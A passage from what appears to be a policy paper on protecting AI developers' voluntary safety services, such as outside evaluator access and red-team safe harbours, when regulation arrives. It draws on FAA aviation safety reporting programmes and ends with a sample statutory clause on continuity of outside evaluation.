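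That assumption can fail if an incident affects only the covered developers. Suppose they all use the same testing contractor, and an accident in its systems leads them to shorten every hacking test by four days. The uncovered developers use other contractors, so the accident doesn't affect their tests. The calculation still gives −4, even though the duty had no effect.

An incident can also hide a duty's effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators deeper access. If an incident added three days at the covered developers only, a measured fall of four days would mean the duty had removed seven.

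Monthly figures can help to separate the effects of the accident and the duty by showing whether access fell after one or the other. The regulator could also look at tests that the accident did not affect. If the covered developers shortened their hacking tests but not their biological ones, and the duty applies equally to both, the accident is the more likely cause.

### Why the test is hard for AI

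There are very few frontier developers, so one company can determine the result. Suppose the example has four covered developers. Three gave evaluators 18 days both before and after the duty, while the fourth cut access from 26 days to two. The average still falls from 20 days to 14. If the regulator leaves out the fourth company, the average stays at 18 days and the estimate changes from −4 days to +2. The regulator should therefore look at each company separately and repeat the calculation, leaving out one company at a time.

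Chance is also hard to rule out when there are few developers. If the law covers three of six developers, those three would make the three largest cuts by luck alone one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. With two covered developers out of four, the equivalent pattern would occur by luck one time in six.

Developers also tend to offer a service on the same terms worldwide. If a Californian duty leads a company to cut its testing everywhere, comparing its conduct in California and Britain will show no difference. Uncovered companies may copy covered ones. If the uncovered developers in the example cut two days only because their larger rivals had cut more, the duty's effect on the covered group was six days, not four.

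A long delay between passing a law and applying it, such as the year's gap for New York's RAISE Act, causes a different measurement error. If covered developers went from 20 days to 15 during the gap, then to 14 after the law took effect, a regulator that started measuring only when it took effect would record a fall of one day instead of six. The regulator should keep separate figures for the periods before the bill, between its signing and the date it takes effect, and after that date.

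Secret contracts make this harder to check. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, so published evaluations may not show what evaluators asked for and did not get. A regulator with the power to demand contracts could see this, but outside researchers could not easily check its work. Removing the companies' names before publication would do little to hide their identities when there are only three or four of them.

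With so few companies, the calculation is more useful for ruling out explanations than for measuring an effect precisely, so regulators should usually give more weight to notices and internal documents written before a cut.

### The case against monitoring

Monitoring could discourage voluntary services, because a company that must report every service and give long notice before ending one may start fewer. Suppose a six-month trial of a new service costs a developer 1 unit and has a one in three chance of success, which would be worth 4 units. The expected gain is 4/3 − 1, or about 0.33 units, so the developer runs the trial. If it must give six months' notice before ending a failed trial, it has a two in three chance of paying another unit to keep the service running. The developer then expects to lose about 0.33 units, so it doesn't run the trial.

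Medical manufacturers have made similar complaints. Vollebregt warned that a hospital might switch suppliers after a notice, even if the shortage never happened, and that competitors could use freedom-of-information requests to obtain what companies tell regulators. Citeline's *Legal Overview Of MDR's 'Overly Broad And Vague Article 10a'* reports that a German law firm called the rule, read literally, "a massive administrative burden". The firm also objected that national regulators had no clear measures to take after receiving a notice.

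The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) accepts that overly onerous rules may lead manufacturers, especially smaller ones, to stop supplying devices or delay new ones. But this refers to the device rules as a whole, which include certification that costs far more than a notice. None of this shows that notice requirements alone have reduced the number of products. The risk may be greater for voluntary safety services, because a manufacturer that leaves the market loses sales, while a developer that never starts a bug bounty loses little. LinkedIn's complaint about "auditing challenges" when it dropped its disinformation measures suggests that scrutiny can discourage companies from offering such measures.

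Kolt and colleagues suggest making reporting more attractive by sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some themselves. This would appeal most to companies that expect to learn from their rivals, and less to those that believe they are ahead.

A regulator can also avoid much of the harm by requiring less of developers. It could exempt trials for their first year and services with few users, and gather what it can from published documents and evaluators before asking developers. Six months' notice makes sense only for established services that outsiders depend on. For other services, a short annual confirmation that they are still running would reveal most closures, though it would miss some cases where a developer had narrowed a service.

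## How regulators can protect voluntary safety services

American aviation has had both voluntary and mandatory safety reporting for more than 30 years. Airlines must report accidents and certain equipment failures, and many of their employees also voluntarily report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, encourages voluntary reports by limiting how they can be used. Even so, four airlines temporarily lost their pilots' reporting programmes between 2006 and 2009 in disputes over punishment. When a later rule made formal safety management compulsory, the FAA let airlines count their voluntary programmes towards meeting it.

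### How airline employees report their own mistakes

Suppose a pilot briefly flies at the wrong altitude and nobody else notices. The pilot can report this through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes what happens next:

1. A committee reviews the report. The airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union each have a representative on it.
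2. The members try to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If they can't agree about a possible violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it.
3. The pilot completes any corrective action, such as retraining.
4. The FAA takes no action against the pilot, and the airline may not use the report to discipline them. The airline may still act on evidence it obtained independently.

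The committee excludes reports that involve reckless or deliberate violations, crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification. The FAA gives up some punishments in return for information, much of which it says it could not get otherwise.

In a second programme, airlines analyse data that their aircraft record on ordinary flights to find trends such as unusually fast descents. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using this data to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, share summary statistics and report the corrections it makes. An airline may monitor its flights without FAA approval, but then it does not have this protection.

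Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part without such a rule. They stood to benefit from the rule, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that fear of sanctions kept some people and companies out of voluntary programmes. Equipment costs were another deterrent, especially for smaller airlines, and legal protection does not reduce them.

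Under a separate regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA can protect safety information that people provide voluntarily if disclosing it would discourage them from providing it (eCFR, *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*). The agency then refuses freedom-of-information requests for it. It also resists subpoenas, unless a court orders the release or the person who submitted the information agrees with the FAA to release it. The same facts aren't protected if the FAA learns them from another source, so an airline can't hide a problem by putting it in a voluntary report.

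Part 193 does not stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copies. In August 2006 a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. The people suing the airline asked for its ASAP reports, and in 2008 a federal judge ordered Comair to provide them. He reasoned that Congress had exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests but not from court-ordered disclosure, according to the aviation news service AIN (2008). Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) notes that two other federal courts had read the regulations the same way.

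### Why four airlines lost their programmes

Pilots stopped taking part in ASAP, a voluntary error-reporting programme, at Delta in 2006 and at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. At all four airlines, management and the union disagreed about whether the company could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). Pilots at American, where ASAP began in 1994, complained that the company had punished people for lapses they had reported themselves (AVweb's *Voluntary Error Reporting Dropped*).

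The programmes were easy to lose because each one expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. A dispute could therefore end a programme that everyone said they wanted. A safety manager at American told AeroSafety World that the problems would probably not have arisen without the renewal requirement. The safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association disagreed. He thought new managers and union officials needed an occasion to rebuild trust.

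Delta and its pilots agreed to restore their programme in January 2009, after more than two years. American's returned on 27 March, and the Flight Safety Foundation's president called it "the last big program" to come back (*FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009)). But in August 2010 the union for Comair's mechanics left a separate ASAP, saying it had lost faith that anyone would run the programme properly (AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010)).

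The FAA has since removed the expiry date, so programmes now continue indefinitely, with a review every two years. This prevents accidental lapses, but any party, including a union that distrusts the programme, may leave at any time and for any reason.

No new duty caused these withdrawals, so none of them was crowding out. The dispute over discipline explains the lapse of Comair's programme better than the court order earlier that year does, since the dispute also ended programmes at airlines that had received no such order. The order may still have worried Comair's pilots.

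### When safety management became compulsory

A safety management system (SMS) is a company's formal process for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the solutions work. The FAA first required airlines to have an SMS, and in April 2024 it extended the duty to charter operators, air tour companies and some aircraft manufacturers. An SMS must normally include a confidential channel for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. The FAA (2024) said that an existing Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) would satisfy this requirement for the employees it covered. An airline with an ASAP therefore did not need to build a second reporting system for those employees, which gave it a new reason to keep the program.

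The FAA acknowledged that the new duty would also remove some warnings' protection from freedom-of-information requests. The 2024 rule requires companies to warn whoever is best placed to deal with a hazard, which is sometimes the FAA itself. The law at the time protected safety information mainly if a company had submitted it voluntarily, and warnings to the FAA were now compulsory.

Congress fixed this less than three weeks after the FAA published the rule. The U.S. Code now also protects information that companies submit for a safety management system, "including a system required by regulation". An AI law could easily create the same problem if it required outside testing while an older law protected only voluntary test reports.

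Voluntary reporting seems to have grown over the longer term. Nearly 170 Aviation Safety Action Programs were running at the end of 2008, and by March 2020 companies had set up more than 900 since the programme began, according to FAA (2020). The second figure may include programmes that have ended, so it can't show whether the duty to have a safety management system helped or hurt. It suggests, though, that the lapses of 2008 did not deter other companies.

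### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a company or researcher from liability for specified conduct. It is the obvious remedy when a company cuts a service because it fears lawsuits or fines.

Section 230(c)(2) of the US Communications Decency Act is a well-known example. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it screened what users wrote, so a service that screened nothing was legally safer. A year later, Congress protected online services that remove objectionable material "in good faith", and those that give others the technical means to filter it. The second protection could plausibly cover a free safety classifier such as Llama Guard. The section removes a reason to stop moderating, but it does not require services to moderate or give them a new reason to do so.

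Outside researchers need protection from developers too. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of attack a red team would try, so a researcher who finds a serious fault risks a lawsuit or a closed account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosing faults responsibly. These promises would be voluntary, so a developer could withdraw them like any other voluntary safety service unless a statute made them permanent.

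These promises would not help a developer that worries about what the researcher will find. To address that worry, a regulator could agree not to use evaluators' reports to impose penalties, as the FAA does with flight data. The Comair case shows that such an agreement does not protect the reports in private lawsuits. Barring their use there entirely would be hard to justify, since the victims of an accident may need them to prove what the company knew. The Kentucky court let the plaintiffs see the reports but kept them from the public.

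A safe harbour can also protect conduct that deserves punishment. The DOT Office of Inspector General audited ASAP after an FAA inspector complained that a committee had accepted a report about a fatal accident (*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits*, 2009). The auditors wanted clearer exclusions and told the FAA to remind employees that the programme was not an amnesty, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. A safe harbour for AI testing should likewise exclude deliberate violations and incidents that seriously hurt people.

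Protection should also depend on whether a developer looks for faults, not on whether the result is favourable. Some of the American proposals that LawAI criticises would protect developers that pass an audit, which would reward them for choosing a lenient auditor. A developer that gets the same protection whatever the evaluator finds does not have that reason to avoid a strict one.

### Credit towards compliance

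If a voluntary service counts towards a legal duty, the company has a new reason to keep it once it can no longer use the service to pre-empt regulation. The company also saves staff time by not doing similar work twice. Both benefits applied when the FAA accepted the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) as part of a safety management system (SMS).

A regulator risks relaxing its supervision of companies that take part. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They found that plants in the programme had fewer planned inspections from the workplace safety agency OSHA than other plants, and possibly more lenient ones. The overall chance of an inspection was no lower, but planned inspections are the only type that a plant's recent performance does not trigger, so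 they are the most likely to find a hazard before anything has gone wrong.

Planning fewer inspections for members would make sense if membership reliably showed that a plant was safe, but a company can also join a programme to attract less scrutiny. An AI regulator might similarly pay less attention to Anthropic because METR works inside it, even though METR doesn't have the regulator's powers or access to everything.

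Regulators should therefore credit a voluntary service only toward the requirement it meets. The FAA did this with companies that had voluntarily adopted a safety management system before 2024. They could reuse their existing procedures but still had to meet every part of the new rule. Some had asked for more credit for acting early, and they may be less willing to act early next time.

A government can also reward safety work without relaxing any duty. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes tax credits for safety research, priority in government purchasing and a presidential medal. He acknowledges that companies might relabel ordinary AI research as safety work to get the tax credit, but thinks a modest subsidy would not make relabeling worth the trouble. A subsidy that small might not change a rich company's plans much, but Arbel argues that it could still influence where a research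 director assigns the next team of engineers.

Arbel also points to OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Since workplaces must meet high standards to join, many were probably safer than average before they joined.

### Exemptions from conflicting laws

If a law prohibits a service, rewarding a company for offering it won't make it legal. The company needs an exemption, like the one Europe adopted for scanning messages. A future export order on AI models could similarly exempt named safety testers from the start.

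Exemptions often have an end date. If negotiators miss that deadline, the service becomes unlawful, even when most of them want to keep it. ASAP once had the same weakness, and the FAA's solution of regular reviews without automatic expiry would prevent the problem here too. But an exemption without an end date can outlast its purpose, as the SEC's relief for bond sellers arguably has.

Whether an exemption should continue or expire by default depends on what protections it sets aside. An exemption that lets a British government tester use an American model does the public little harm, so it could reasonably continue until someone ends it. One that allows companies to search private messages intrudes on millions of people, so lawmakers have a stronger reason to make its supporters justify renewing it. They could schedule the renewal vote a year before the exemption expires to leave time to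 resolve a disagreement.

### A duty to keep existing services

A law can forbid companies from cutting safety services they already provide. This *maintenance duty* works even if a company no longer has its own reasons to continue, and it doesn't require agreement on what every company should do.

A duty to maintain voluntary services puts the heaviest burden on the companies that have been most generous. If one developer gives evaluators 20 days with each model and its rival gives them none, the first must keep providing 20 days while the rival still owes nothing. Other developers would learn to avoid starting services that they might never be allowed to stop.

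ASAP instead lets every party leave whenever it likes, which makes joining less risky. Compulsion would also have achieved little at American or Comair, because a pilot who expects punishment can keep quiet. An AI developer under a maintenance duty could similarly provide the full 20 days but answer evaluators' questions slowly and tell its staff to say as little as possible.

A duty to maintain a voluntary safety service is most useful as a short transitional measure. It can keep the service going while a company hires compliance staff or while a regulator decides whether to require the service permanently. It should cover things that are easy to check, such as days of access and the right to publish.

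### Compulsory services

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, supported a compulsory SMS because few companies had joined the FAA's voluntary programme. It cited a helicopter operator whose aircraft crashed in Calabasas, California, in January 2020. The operator's SMS lacked documented safety policies and evaluations, and the operator rejected the board's recommendation to join the FAA programme.

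Regulators can make a service compulsory, which covers companies like this one and prevents a careful company from losing business to a rival that saves money by doing less. But a careful company may treat the legal minimum as a target, as some generous Indian firms did. A uniform rule can also be a poor fit for small companies. Charter and air tour operators told the FAA that a safety management system would divert resources from safety. The FAA kept the requirement but excused certain one-person operators from running a reporting system, because the same person would have filed and received the reports.

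Some information is also hard to compel. An independent team that reviewed the FAA in 2008 found wide agreement that most of the information needed for further safety improvements would never surface unless people volunteered it. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of voluntary reports would disappear under threat of prosecution and penalties. They were campaigning for legal protection, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it is plausible that few pilots would report a mistake no one else had noticed if they could lose their licence for it.

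Similarly, an AI law could require developers to give evaluators access to a model, enough time and the right to publish, all of which a regulator can verify. To get candid conversations with staff, it would have to rely more on protecting the people who speak.

### Public replacements

A government can also provide the service itself. The FAA pays for the national Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from the whole industry. The space agency NASA runs it, so people can report to an agency that does not regulate them (FAA). The regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots at American Airlines could still use this system after their own programme lapsed, but it had no committee that could correct problems at their airline.

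Public funding works well for safety tools. The FAA funds software that companies first used for voluntary reporting and can now also use for a compulsory safety management system. Basic access is free. A government could similarly pay a university to keep one version of a comment filter running for researchers who are losing access to Perspective API.

Public funding is less useful for testing frontier models. A government institute can hire excellent evaluators, but it still needs access to the model, and AISI lost some of its access in 2026 despite being publicly funded. A public service can also lose its funding in the next budget, and offering it for free may lead companies to close their own services.

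### Matching the tool to the cause

| Tool | Cause of withdrawal it addresses | What it cannot fix | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Fear of lawsuits or penalties | A company's lack of interest in the service | Protects serious misconduct |
| Compliance credit | Loss of the pre-emption motive; shortage of staff | A prohibition | Regulator supervises participants less |
| Exemption | A law that prohibits the service | High running costs | Lapses too soon or lasts too long |
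| Maintenance duty | Loss of the pre-emption motive; temporary shortage of staff | Companies that never offered the service | Discourages new services |
| Compulsory service | Loss of the pre-emption motive; pressure from less careful rivals | Reluctance to share information | Companies do only the minimum |
| Public replacement | Departure from the market; high running costs | Lack of access to private models | Loses funding or displaces private services |

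The first section's invented example shows why the match matters. A legal risk of 1.5 units raised the cost of outside testing from 4 to 5.5, above its benefit of 5, so the developer dropped the service. A safe harbour that reduced the risk to 0.5 would lower the cost to 4.5, below the benefit, and the developer would keep the service.

If the new law also removed the pre-emption motive, the benefit would fall to 3. Even a perfect safe harbour would leave a cost of 4, so the developer would still stop testing. With the partial safe harbour, the developer would keep testing only if it also received a compliance credit worth at least 1.5.

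### A sample clause

A law that leaves outside testing optional, as California's does, could combine several of these tools to protect the access that evaluators already have. One version might read:

> **Continuity of outside evaluation**
>
> This section applies to any developer that let an outside evaluator test a model before release during the 12 months before the introduction of this Act. The developer must offer that evaluator equivalent access to its next two major models, with at least as many working days, an equally complete version of the model and the same right to publish. The developer may use a different evaluator if the regulator agrees that the replacement is equally capable and independent. The developer may suspend access to obey a law or court order, or to prevent serious harm, but it must notify the regulator within five business days, give its reasons and restore access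 when those reasons no longer apply. Access under this section counts towards any duty in this Act to obtain outside testing, but not towards any other duty. The regulator may not use an evaluator's report to penalise a developer for a fault that the developer promptly corrects, unless the case involves a deliberate violation, a false statement or an incident that causes death or serious injury. The regulator may still use evidence from other sources. The developer may not sue an evaluator, or close the evaluator's accounts, for good-faith testing that follows the agreed rules.

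The first paragraph looks back from the date the bill was introduced, so a developer can't escape it by cutting access while legislators debate. A developer that expected the bill could still cut access before that date. In paragraph 6, the exclusions for deliberate violations and false statements follow ASAP, while the exclusion for death or serious injury is closer to the NASA system's exclusion of accidents. Paragraph 6 limits only the regulator, so people harmed by a model could still ask a court for the report.

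Paragraph 4 would have allowed Anthropic's halt to hacking tests in July 2026, because the company was trying to prevent further accidents. An informal White House request to keep a model from British testers would not have been a valid reason to suspend access. The clause would have preserved the access OpenAI actually gave Apollo, but not the employee-like access Altman had promised.

The duty ends after two models to limit the burden on developers that offered voluntary safety services before the law. If developers release models at the pace of Anthropic's Mythos releases in 2026, legislators would have well under a year to decide whether to make outside testing compulsory.
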